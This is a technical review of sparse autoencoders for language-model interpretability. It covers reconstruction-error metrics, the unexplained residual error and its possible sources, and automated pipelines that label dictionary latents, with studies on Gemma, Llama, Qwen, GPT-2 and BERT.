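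Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside PC1 was typically only 1.02 to 1.05 times the total FVU for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. The median ratio was 2.1 for the newer Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen-Scope. The Qwen team doesn't state its cut-off for filtering out extremely large activations, so Delisle and Tan tried several. Removing about 0.8% of activations at early and middle layers was enough to lower the Qwen-Scope ratio to about 1.03. Both Qwen-Scope ratios are correct, but they were measured on different sets of tokens.

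Leaving out the first token of each text is a simpler remedy, but it doesn't always work. In Llama 3.1 8B it cuts PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, while in Qwen 2.5 7B the share stays at 99.7%.

The SAEs also use more latents than they need to represent PC1. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen 2.5 7B had directions that partly align with PC1. Many different sets of directions can combine to form PC1, and each training run produced a different set. When Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose without them, an average of 47 of GPT-2's top 50 had no close match in another run. Labels for these latents therefore largely describe how one training run happened to divide up PC1.

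To fix this, they subtract the PC1 component before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the FVU outside PC1 by 33.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B and by 0.8–4.9% for the other models they tested. However, PC1 then bypasses the dictionary, so it has no latent or label.

### Putting the reconstruction back

The second approach measures the model's loss when it runs on the reconstructions. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. An increase of 0.2 means that these probabilities typically fall by about 18%.

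Papers often report this result as loss recovered, which compares the reconstruction with a baseline where the activations are destroyed:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

Suppose the clean model has a loss of 2.4, and the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 2.6. If setting the activations to zero raises the loss to 12.4, the SAE recovers 9.8 points of that 10-point increase, or 98%. If the researcher instead replaces the activations with their mean, and the loss rises to 7.4, the SAE recovers 4.8 of 5 points, or 96%. The unrecovered share doubles from 2% to 4%, although the reconstruction damages the model by the same amount. Shi and colleagues note that researchers use both baselines and that the resulting scores aren't comparable.

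Neither baseline is demanding. Setting the whole residual stream to zero makes a language model's predictions so bad that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the loss. Gao and colleagues therefore convert the added loss into training compute, by estimating how much compute it would take to train a model of the same family that performs only as well as the subject model running on reconstructions. The 10% figure for their GPT-4 dictionary comes from this conversion, yet the same dictionary recovers 98.2% of the loss relative to zeroing the stream.

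These figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If every tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.2, the SAE in the example, which adds 0.2, would undo a tenfold increase while still scoring 98%. Converting loss to compute requires a series of models trained in the same way, which limits who can do it. The conversion also matches only the average loss, and a large model running on faulty activations may make quite different mistakes from a smaller model with the same loss.

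The plain increase in loss is easier to obtain. The table lists it for seven of the models in Delisle and Tan's study, next to both versions of the FVU.

| Subject model | PC1's share of variance | FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 0.108 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
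| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 0.089 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

Total FVU is 180 times lower for the Qwen dictionary than for the Gemma 2 9B dictionary, yet the Qwen dictionary adds more loss when inserted. FVU outside PC1 predicts added loss better, but still not well. It is similar for Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, although the added loss is almost three times as high for Pythia. FVU is more useful for comparing dictionaries of different widths on the same layer. Gao and colleagues found a clean power-law relationship between squared error and added loss when they varied only the width.

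One reason for the mismatch is that squared error rewards an SAE for reconstructing whatever varies most, which need not be what the model uses most. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers split concept vectors into two parts. The first part, built from directions that the model's output is sensitive to, held only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held over 90% of the variance, did so in 5%. The experiment used a proprietary model, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. It also didn't test whether SAEs tend to miss the part that the output is sensitive to.

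### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

If an SAE missed only unimportant noise, its errors should do little harm for their size. One can check this by comparing the reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation.

Loss is a crude measure for this comparison because it depends only on the probability of the correct token. If a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a replacement changes these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the loss stays the same when the first token is correct. Researchers therefore use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares whole distributions. It is zero when two distributions are identical and about 0.42 in this example.

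In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing GPT-2 small's residual stream activations with SAE reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as replacing them with random points at the same distance from the originals. He called the reconstruction errors pathological. The result suggested that SAEs systematically miss information the model uses, so reducing the squared error further might not help much.

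*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the test with random errors that better match real activations. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In a space with 768 dimensions, most of a random vector's length lies along directions in which the activations hardly vary, and the model responds weakly to those. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two real activations from other texts, or between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. They scaled each difference to the length of the SAE error.

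Most of the gap disappeared with these baselines. At layer 6, SAE errors and random errors caused nearly the same KL divergence. According to the abstract, the errors are no longer pathologically high, but the paper also reports considerable variation between layers, which it does not explain. The experiments cover only GPT-2 small.

I don't think this shows that SAE errors are harmless. If activations are sums of feature directions, the difference between two activations is an arbitrary mixture of features, so an SAE error is about as harmful as adding the same amount of unrelated content. That is less alarming than Gurnee's result but still bad.

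A large error can also have little effect on the model's predictions if the SAE is trained to preserve them. End-to-end SAEs are trained this way, either in addition to or instead of reconstructing the model's activations. Lee and Heimersheim note that these SAEs generally have large squared errors but low KL divergence. When they scaled up the errors, the predictions changed little until the error reached a length of about 50, then changed sharply.

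### Replacing several layers at once

All the figures so far come from replacing one site at a time. But anyone who claims to have explained every layer needs the reconstructions to work together, and the loss from replacing all the layers at once isn't simply the sum of the single-layer losses.

In *RESAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) measure the discrepancy by subtracting the sum of the separate losses from the joint loss. If four replacements each add 0.2 to the loss on their own but add 0.5 together, the discrepancy is −0.3. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia 1.4B, which has 24 layers. For ordinary SAEs the discrepancy was strongly negative, especially when few latents were active, so the replacements did less damage together than the sum of their separate effects. This makes sense if the SAEs miss much of the same information, because information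 lost at one layer can't be lost again at a later one.

The result also depends on which activations the SAEs receive. In what Poduval and colleagues call teacher-forced replacement, each SAE receives the activation from a clean run of the model. In sequential replacement, the SAE at layer 6 receives the activation the model computed from the reconstruction at layer 0, and this may be unlike anything in the SAE's training data. Only sequential replacement tests whether the reconstructions work together. If ordinary residual-stream SAEs receive clean inputs and replace the stream at every position, the last replacement overwrites the earlier ones, so their errors never reach the output.

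Poduval and colleagues try to reduce the overlap between layers by fitting a linear map that predicts each selected layer from the previous one, then training the later layer's SAE only on what the map fails to predict. The resulting dictionaries explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs (78–86% compared with 82–90%), but with clean inputs they gave a lower loss at every sparsity level. With 320 active latents per layer, their loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model. Under sequential replacement, ordinary SAEs did better when very few latents were active, and the new dictionaries did better with 160 or 320.

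The comparison somewhat favors the new method. Its reconstruction of layer 18 builds on the reconstructions of the three earlier layers, so it can use four times as many active latents as an ordinary SAE. The linear maps also carry information from layer to layer without any latents. Like the skip connection in a transcoder, they improve the reconstruction but add nothing an explainer could label.

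### Carrying the error along

In circuit tracing, researchers keep errors from accumulating by running the model on one prompt, recording the dictionary's error at each layer and token, and adding it back as a fixed quantity called an error node. The latents and error nodes together then reproduce the model's output on that prompt exactly. This match is not evidence that the latents explain anything, because a dictionary with no latents would also produce it if the error nodes held the entire activation.

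The share of influence that passes through the error nodes is a more informative measure. Shi and colleagues summarize Anthropic's 2025 results for an 18-layer model, where a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents had a replacement score of 0.61. This means that 61% of the influence from input to output, weighted by strength, ran along paths that avoided error nodes, while the other 39% passed through at least one. Single-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents scored 0.37.

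Much of this improvement may come from shorter paths. The average path length fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3, while the completeness score, which measures individual connections instead of whole paths, rose only from 0.78 to 0.80. If each step independently avoided error nodes with a probability equal to the completeness score, the share of clean paths would be $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the single-layer transcoders and $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the cross-layer one. These rough estimates are close to both replacement scores.

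Anthropic's researchers judged that their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. Shi and colleagues warn against treating this quarter, the 39% and an FVU as estimates of the same thing. The quarter is a share of prompts, the 39% is a weighted share of paths and an FVU is a share of variance, with no known way to convert between them.

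Removing the error nodes shows how much a circuit depends on them. In earlier work that Shi and colleagues review, removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted circuits made of SAE latents, while removing those at attention and MLP outputs did less damage. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* reports a similar result for a circuit in Gemma 2 2B that makes verbs agree with their subjects across a relative clause. The circuit failed completely without the residual error nodes, but restoring a narrow group of latents in the later middle layers repaired it. One hypothesis in the post is that the errors contain intermediate stages of features that the model spreads over several layers. What one layer's dictionary misses could then appear as ordinary latents in later layers. The errors are not pure noise, since *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that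 about half of the error vector is linearly predictable from the activation.

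## What the unexplained part contains

Training wider dictionaries would remove any error that comes from features the dictionary was too narrow to learn. Some of the error may instead come from signals that no sparse dictionary represents well, or from mistakes the SAE makes with features it did learn. Adding latents would do little about that part, so it would stay unlabelled. Researchers have tried to distinguish these sources by measuring how the error shrinks as dictionaries grow and how much of it they can predict from the activation.

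### A floor under the error

Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of many widths to convergence and fitted a curve to their errors. Under a plain power law, every doubling of the width $n$ cuts the error by the same percentage. The fit was substantially better when they added a constant $c$, the error that would remain however wide the dictionary became:

$$L(n) = \alpha n^{\beta} + c, \qquad \beta < 0$$

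Here $L$ is the squared error relative to that of always predicting the mean, so it is a form of FVU. For GPT-4 they fitted the width together with the number of active latents, $k$:

$$L(n,k) = \exp(-0.50)\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017 - 0.042\ln k} + \exp(-1.32)\,k^{-0.085}$$

With 128 active latents, the second term is about 0.177, so the floor is about 18% of the variance. At 16.8 million latents, the first term is about 0.054, so the floor makes up roughly three quarters of the remaining error. Halving the first term from there would take about 23 times as many latents.

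Gao and colleagues initially expected no constant term, since a dictionary of unlimited size could reconstruct every activation. They don't claim to fully understand why one appears, but they suspect that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the error from the least structured ones shrinks very slowly. To test this, they trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise with 768 dimensions. As width increased, the error fell with an exponent of −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for GPT-2 small activations of similar dimension. At those rates, a hundredfold increase in width cuts the error by 17% on noise and by 70% on real activations. Over the widths that are practical to train, the error from a noise component would look almost flat, so a fitted curve would represent it as a constant.

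The fitted floor also depends on how many active latents the researcher chooses. It is 0.199 with 32 and 0.177 with 128, so it isn't a property of GPT-4's activations alone. The formula describes only one family of models. Gao and colleagues found that larger subject models need more latents to reach the same error, and that their error falls more slowly as the autoencoder gets wider.

### Predicting the error from the activation

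Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied the error vectors in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, including the full range of widths and sparsity levels at one middle layer of each Gemma model, and SAEs at every layer for comparisons across depth. They ran the subject models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 positions of each, because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. This also excluded the massive activations on first tokens. They fit regressions on 150,000 of the remaining activations, which numbered about 247,000, and tested them on the other 97,000.

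The first regression predicts the squared length of the error, $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$, as $a \cdot x$, where $a$ is a single fitted vector. The $R^2$, the share of the variation the prediction accounts for, was typically between 0.70 and 0.95, though it was lower in the first few layers and fell steeply in the last few. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation or the identity of the token, did much worse outside the first few layers.

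A linear function can sometimes predict a squared length. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, and each is either absent or present at a fixed strength, 2 for the first and 3 for the second. When at least one is present, the activation is $(2,0)$, $(0,3)$ or $(2,3)$, with squared length 4, 9 or 13. The dot product with $(2,3)$ equals the squared length in each case. A linear function can't predict the squared length of Gaussian noise centered on zero, because $v$ and $-v$ are equally likely and have the same length. Engels and colleagues therefore take the high $R^2$ as a sign that much of the error consists of sparse features the SAE hasn't learned yet. But the activation presumably also encodes whether the text is code, poetry or a list of dates, so a linear probe could do well by detecting which kinds of text the SAE reconstructs badly.

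The second regression predicts the whole error vector, using a matrix $B$ such that $Bx$ is close to $x - \hat{x}$. The $R^2$ ranged from 0.15 to 0.72 and was lower for wider dictionaries and for those with a higher L0. If a dictionary has no latent for some direction perpendicular to all the others, the error along that direction is the activation's component there, which a linear map predicts perfectly. A linear map predicts errors from a threshold less well. For example, if a latent's true value $v$ is spread evenly between 0 and 2 and its JumpReLU threshold is 1, the error is $v$ below the threshold and zero above it, and the best straight line accounts for only 20% of the error's variation.

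$B$ does more than correct the length of the reconstructions, which in Gemma Scope are about 10% shorter than the activations. If it only corrected length, $Bx$ would point in nearly the same direction as $x$, but the cosine between them was only about 0.5.

Engels and colleagues call $Bx$ the linear error and whatever is left the nonlinear error. The amount of nonlinear error, as a share of the activation's variance, is

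$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx)$$

If a dictionary has an FVU of 30% and the linear map predicts half of the error, the nonlinear FVU is 15%. Shi and colleagues point out that the common summary that "about half" of the error is linear is less precise than this calculation, because the reported $R^2$ averages over coordinates without weighting them by how much they vary.

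At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU hardly changed with dictionary width at a fixed L0. Wider dictionaries had smaller errors, but a linear map predicted a smaller share of them, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Raising the L0 reduced the nonlinear FVU. At the four other layers examined closely, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat with width, but Gemma Scope has too few SAEs there to be sure of the trend.

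For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with an L0 near 60, Shi and colleagues give the fitted total as

$$\mathrm{FVU}(n) = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

By this formula, the FVU falls from 31% at 16,384 latents to 22% at a million, and approaches 18.6% as the dictionary grows further. This limit is above the flat line for nonlinear error, so if the extrapolation holds, some linear error would remain even with an enormous dictionary. Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 gives a floor of 18.9% at the same sparsity, but the match is probably a coincidence because the subject models and the types of SAE are so different.

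Wider dictionaries also fail on the same tokens as narrower ones. For pairs of SAEs at layer 20, Engels and colleagues tried to predict each token's squared error in the larger SAE by multiplying its squared error in the smaller one by a single constant. This worked well, though less so for SAEs of very different widths. When they split the error on individual tokens into linear and nonlinear parts, the linear part shrank with width and the nonlinear part changed little. Anyone planning to label a wide dictionary can therefore train a narrow one first to find which passages the labels will account for poorly.

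All these figures concern activation variance. The linear–nonlinear split does not show how to divide the other quantities that Shi and colleagues list as "dark matter", such as the share of influence that passes through error nodes. It also may not apply to the variance figure in their table for Claude 3 Sonnet (at least 65% explained at each of three widths), which comes from a different model and different dictionaries.

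### How much the two parts differ

If the linear error consists of missing features and the nonlinear error doesn't, a new SAE should learn the linear error more easily. Engels and colleagues tested this on a dictionary of 16,384 latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, whose error splits into two parts of about equal size. They trained one new SAE on each part for about 100 million tokens. The SAE trained on the linear part ended with an FVU of 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the nonlinear part. They also had a language model explain 1,000 latents from each SAE and used the explanations to predict the latents' activity. The latents from the linear part scored about five percentage points higher.

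These are small differences. An SAE still reconstructs 41% of the variance of the nonlinear error, so that error has considerable structure. The linear error also has an advantage unrelated to missing features, because it is a linear function of the activation and so inherits any sparse structure the activation has. The same problem affects another of the paper's tests, in which the length of the linear error was easier to predict from the activation than the length of the nonlinear error. The activation's own length is almost perfectly predictable, so the length of a linear function of the activation should be fairly predictable too.

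Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affect the subject model's performance, so the nonlinear part isn't just harmless noise. Engels and colleagues added each part back to the reconstruction separately and measured how much of the model's lost performance returned. Each part restored roughly as much as its size would suggest, though the linear part may have restored slightly more.

They also tried to reduce the nonlinear error. They first kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that adds active latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best accounts for the remaining error. With the same number of active latents, this lowered the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged.

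Their second attempt used SAEs attached earlier in the model. They predicted the error at layer 20 from these SAEs' reconstructions of the components that add up to the residual stream there. These reconstructions predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error, and between 6% and 10% of the total error. Layer 20's own reconstruction predicted 50% of the nonlinear error, but this result is weaker evidence because the nonlinear error is defined as what remains of the activation after subtracting that reconstruction and the linear part.

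### Candidates for the missing content

The simplest candidate for what the unexplained part contains is rare features. An SAE gains little from a latent that helps on one token in ten million. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but its largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, had latents for only about 60% of them. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of those latents were alive, so the example doesn't show that 34 million is too few. A dictionary can miss rare features even when it has as many latents as there are features. In a synthetic test that Shi and colleagues review, the data contained 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some far more frequent than others. Dictionaries with 3,200 latents explained 71% of the variance but found only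 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent.

Some features may need more than one dimension. Researchers have found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models, and a curved one that tracks a character count. If an SAE has eight latents evenly spaced around a circle and can use only one at a time, it misses about 5.0% of the variance, and with sixteen it misses 1.3%. If two latents can be active at once, four of them reconstruct the circle exactly. So a curved feature doesn't by itself set a minimum on the unexplained variance, but it does use up latents. With sixteen, each would get a label for its own short arc, and no label would describe the whole circle.

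Dense signals are present on most tokens. Gao and colleagues found the same two latents among the most active in many SAEs for GPT-2 small. One is active on about 40% of tokens, mainly late in the passage, and the other on about 35%, mainly early. Both seemed like they should be active more often, but TopK's fixed quota of active latents probably prevents this. Where the position signal is too weak to be included in the quota, it ends up in the error. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct a single dense direction without error, but a dense signal spread over many dimensions is harder to reconstruct. Gaussian noise is the extreme example.

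The last candidate is failure of the SAE itself, which may choose the wrong latents, get their strengths wrong, or need more training. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) compared SAEs trained on differently scaled inputs and found that, in a small classification setting, longer training cut a gap in reconstruction quality from 0.0198 to 0.0016. They also show that the choice of coordinates determines which errors training penalizes most. If one direction is scaled up by 100 and another is left unchanged, an error in the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error as an error of the same size, measured in the original coordinates, in the second.

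These candidates predict different responses to changes in the SAE.

| Candidate | Effect of a wider dictionary | More direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Rare features | error falls | train on text where the features are common |
| Features with several dimensions | error falls, with more latents per feature | let one unit represent a plane or a curve |
| Dense signals | error barely falls | add a small dense channel next to the latents |
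| Failures of the SAE | error need not fall | search for better active latents with the dictionary fixed, or train longer |

The gradient pursuit experiment is an example of the last test, and its small gain suggests that choosing the wrong latents accounts for little of the error. But gradient pursuit is an approximate search, and it can't correct slightly wrong dictionary directions.

Engels and colleagues propose a way to match the candidates to their two kinds of error. They model the error as a sum:

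$$x - \hat{x} = \text{absent features} + \text{dense component} + \text{introduced error}$$

Introduced error is what the SAE gets wrong about features it has learned. They hypothesize that the linear part consists mostly of absent features and the dense component, and the nonlinear part mostly of introduced error. To test this, they needed activations with known contents, so they used an SAE's reconstructions in place of real activations. They hid some latents to imitate absent features, added noise to the activations to imitate a dense component, and added noise to the output to imitate introduced error. In this test, the correlation between the estimate and the added noise was 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for introduced error.

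The method failed on a second set of synthetic data, made from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Neither the activations nor the reconstructions contained noise, so all of the error came from hidden features. The reconstruction and the linear error together should have explained the same share of the variance however many features were hidden, but the share dipped when an intermediate number were hidden. The method's estimate of nonlinear error therefore changed with the number of hidden features, even though they were the only source of error. Engels and colleagues suggest that random directions lack the structure of real ones, and other work has found that they imitate activations poorly.

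Superposition alone can produce this kind of mistake. In the earlier example, two features are stored in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. If the dictionary recovers $f_1$ perfectly but has no latent for $f_2$, the error consists entirely of a missing feature. But if the two features are independent and equally variable, a linear function of $h$ predicts only half of the variance of $f_2$, and the other half counts as nonlinear error. How much of the real nonlinear error arises this way depends on how strongly missing features overlap with learned ones, and measuring that overlap would require knowing the missing features.

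### Dictionaries for one kind of text

O'Neill and colleagues tested the rare-feature explanation by training SAEs only on medical text. A feature for glandular fever is extremely rare in web text but fairly common in medical exams, so a dictionary trained only on exams should be much more likely to learn a latent for it. They trained JumpReLU SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B on 195,000 medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens, and compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs of matching capacity.

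The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance at every sparsity level and did less damage to the model's predictions. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and for hair cells in the ear. The Gemma Scope latents that O'Neill and colleagues give as examples on the same subject matter respond to words such as "often" and "get".

O'Neill and colleagues then repeated the error regressions on Gemma 2 9B. The length and direction of the medical SAEs' errors were harder to predict linearly than Gemma Scope's, and the nonlinear FVU was higher. They conclude that specialized training captures most of the missing linear structure and leaves a smaller, more purely nonlinear error. This fits the idea that much of the linear error consists of features too rare for a general dictionary.

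They define nonlinear FVU as a share of the activation's variance, so the medical SAEs, which score higher on it, seem to have more nonlinear error in total, as well as a higher proportion of nonlinear error. Moving latents from general features to medical ones wouldn't cause that. Short training might, since the medical SAEs saw 49 million tokens and Gemma Scope's saw at least 4 billion.

It is also uncertain whether the gain comes from the medical content. About 183,000 of the examples are multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and O'Neill and colleagues put all the examples into a uniform format so that the SAEs would need fewer latents for the structure of the text. A control trained on equally uniform questions about law or geography would show how much of the gain comes from the format.

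Specialized dictionaries multiply the work of explaining a whole model. Each layer would need one dictionary per domain, each with its own latents to label. It would also need a rule for deciding which dictionary applies to a passage, including passages that span domains, such as one about a lawsuit over a misdiagnosis.

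## Writing an explanation for every unit

Once the dictionaries exist, the explainer has to label every latent in them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduces an open-source pipeline for this and applies it to dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### From activations to a label

The pipeline first runs the subject model and its SAE over 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public corpus of training text, in windows of 256 tokens. It records where each latent is active and how strongly, so one pass is enough for the whole dictionary. For each latent, it then picks 40 examples of 32 tokens, and the active tokens can be anywhere in an example.

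The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, receives each example as ordinary text with the active tokens between double angle brackets, followed by a list of those tokens' activation strengths. In one sample case in the prompt, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." The prompt instructs the explainer to write a short description and not to list several possibilities.

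A unit that responds to unrelated things still gets a single description. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead splits a neuron's explanation into separate meanings.

The examples can also be too short to include what made a latent active. Gemma and Llama compute a token's activation from that token and the ones before it, so if the active token is fifth in an example, the explainer gets only four tokens of earlier context. A latent that is active on the second mention of a name, 100 tokens after the first, would look like a latent for names. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on latents that depend on long contexts, and leave them for future work.

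Another limitation is that the latent is active in every example. For the earlier latent for full stops that close a quotation, the examples would include an ordinary, unmarked full stop only if one fell within the same 32 tokens, so the explainer could easily give the mistaken explanation "full stops".

Paulo and colleagues compared settings on about 500 latents using two accuracy scores. Detection tests whether a scorer can use the label to pick out passages that activate the latent, and fuzzing tests whether it can tell correctly marked tokens from wrongly marked ones. Random labels had a median of 0.51 on each. Showing the explainer 40 examples instead of 10 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76, and 60 examples gave 0.75. Asking the explainer to reason step by step didn't help.

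A smaller explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.70. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.75, as did a human who labelled 100 latents. So beyond a certain size, a better explainer doesn't seem to help much with this prompt, though Paulo and colleagues optimized the prompt for Llama, not Claude.

### The cost of labelling

Paulo and colleagues put the cost of explaining a million latents at $200. This looks low, because their scoring figures imply a price of about $0.34 per million tokens for Llama 70B. At that rate, the 1,280 tokens of example text per latent would come to about $440 per million latents, before any instructions or output. In July 2024, EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, reported that a million labels from an earlier version cost $160 with GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using prompts of about 960 tokens.

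Labelling is cheap compared with scoring, whichever figure is right. The wider all-layer dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B have 16.5 million latents, which would cost $3,300 to label at $200 per million. Scoring them all with Llama 70B on 100 passages per latent would cost about $97,000 for detection and about $112,000 for fuzzing. The cost of scoring is probably one reason so many public labels have no score.

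### Latents with too few examples

A latent that is never active in the 10 million tokens gets no label. How many latents this affects depends heavily on the text, as Paulo and colleagues found for the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries with 131,000 latents per layer:

| Text | Window | Never active | Active at most about 200 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 256 tokens | 15% | 30% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 1,024 tokens | 5% | – |
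| The Pile | 256 tokens | 1% | 15% |

The SAEs were trained on windows of 1,024 tokens, and the Pile is closer to their training text than RedPajama-v2 is. Most of the latents in the 15% are therefore only inactive on this sample, not dead. Across all 42 layers, 15% is about 826,000 latents without a label, and 1% is about 55,000. A paper could accurately report label coverage of either 85% or 99% for the same dictionaries, so it should also report the corpus, its size and the window length.

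Wider dictionaries lose more latents this way. Only about 10% of the latents in the 16,000-latent dictionaries were active fewer than 200 times on RedPajama-v2. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the wider dictionaries learned more latents specific to their training data.

A latent with few activations can get a label that nobody can test properly. If it is active in 40 passages, the explainer uses them all, and none are left for scoring. In their intervention experiments, Paulo and colleagues dropped every latent with fewer than 200 activations.

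Searching more text would help, but a latent can also be labelled without a corpus. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) put each token of the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and record which tokens activate the latent. A language model then writes a description and revises it after testing it on new prompts, some that should activate the latent and some near misses that shouldn't. On 100 latents, the final descriptions scored 88.5% on such prompts when they started from the templates and 91.4% when they started from corpus examples. The templates would miss a latent that needs a whole paragraph to activate, unless the language model also changes the surrounding text.

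Other methods use only the latent's direction. In May 2026 Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries and labels from many research groups, fed latent directions to a natural language autoencoder, a model that turns activations into prose. The resulting explanations sometimes matched the passages that activate the latent most. *SAEVerbalizer Data* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also generates explanations from a latent's representation, and uses existing Neuronpedia labels as the reference. Such methods could in principle label every latent, including those that are never active, though a label can't be scored on activity if the latent has no known activity.

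### Choosing the examples

The simplest choice is to show the explainer the passages that activate a latent most strongly. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* labelling method does this, showing 24 tokens around each of the strongest activations. The alternatives are to draw passages at random from all those that activate the latent, or to divide them into ten groups by activation strength and take the same number from each.

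Labels written from only the strongest activations tend to be narrow, because those examples often resemble each other in ways that weaker ones don't. One latent in Paulo and colleagues' dictionaries is active on "buffer", "buff" and the name Buffy. Its strongest examples were all about buffers, so the label described things that separate or protect, and it got a detection score of 0.74. When the explainer was given examples from the whole range of activations, its label also covered the other words and scored 0.93.

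Showing the explainer examples from the whole range of activation strengths can fail in the opposite way. When 40 examples are drawn evenly from ten groups by strength, 36 come from outside the strongest tenth, and weak activations often have little to do with what the latent mainly represents. The explainer has to fit one short description to all of them, and sometimes the only thing they share is grammar. For a latent that is most active on descriptions of food and leftovers, examples from the whole range produced a label about words near prepositions and articles. That label had a detection score of 0.54, barely better than chance, compared with 0.89 for the label produced from the strongest examples.

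The median scores differ much less than these two cases:

| Examples shown | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest only | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Equal numbers from each strength group | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Choosing examples at random gives nearly the same result as choosing them from each group, because both methods pick a similar mix of passages. If each group holds a tenth of the activating passages, a random draw of 40 includes about four from each group and misses any particular group only 1.5% of the time.

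The comparison also somewhat favours these two methods, because it drew equal numbers of test passages from the ten strength groups. Paulo and colleagues point out that a test on the strongest activations alone would have hidden the weakness of the narrow labels. Since labels are so cheap, one could write both a narrow and a broad label for each latent and keep the one that scores better. This would double the scoring, and the winning label would need a final score on fresh passages, because picking the better of two scores inflates the result.

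### The same unit in different texts

All these methods draw their examples from one corpus, and the corpus can determine what a unit seems to mean. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this with BERT, an early language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They fed the model 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of novels. For each unit, they looked at the ten sentences from each source that activated it most.

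On the Quora questions, unit 221 seemed to be about the meaning of songs, and its top sentences included questions about songs by Eric Clapton and Johnny Cash. On one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, the top sentences were about characters pulling a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Each pattern would have made a convincing label.

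Two annotators looked for patterns in the top sentences of 25 randomly chosen units and in random sets of sentences, without knowing which were which. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, but they agreed on one in only 14% of the random sets. So the patterns were real, but they changed with the source of the sentences. Each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources.

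Bolukbasi and colleagues give a mostly geometric explanation. Sentences from each source occupy their own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region for each source. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings are close together, so the top ten sentences often share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with it. Random directions produced patterns as often as the units did (82%).

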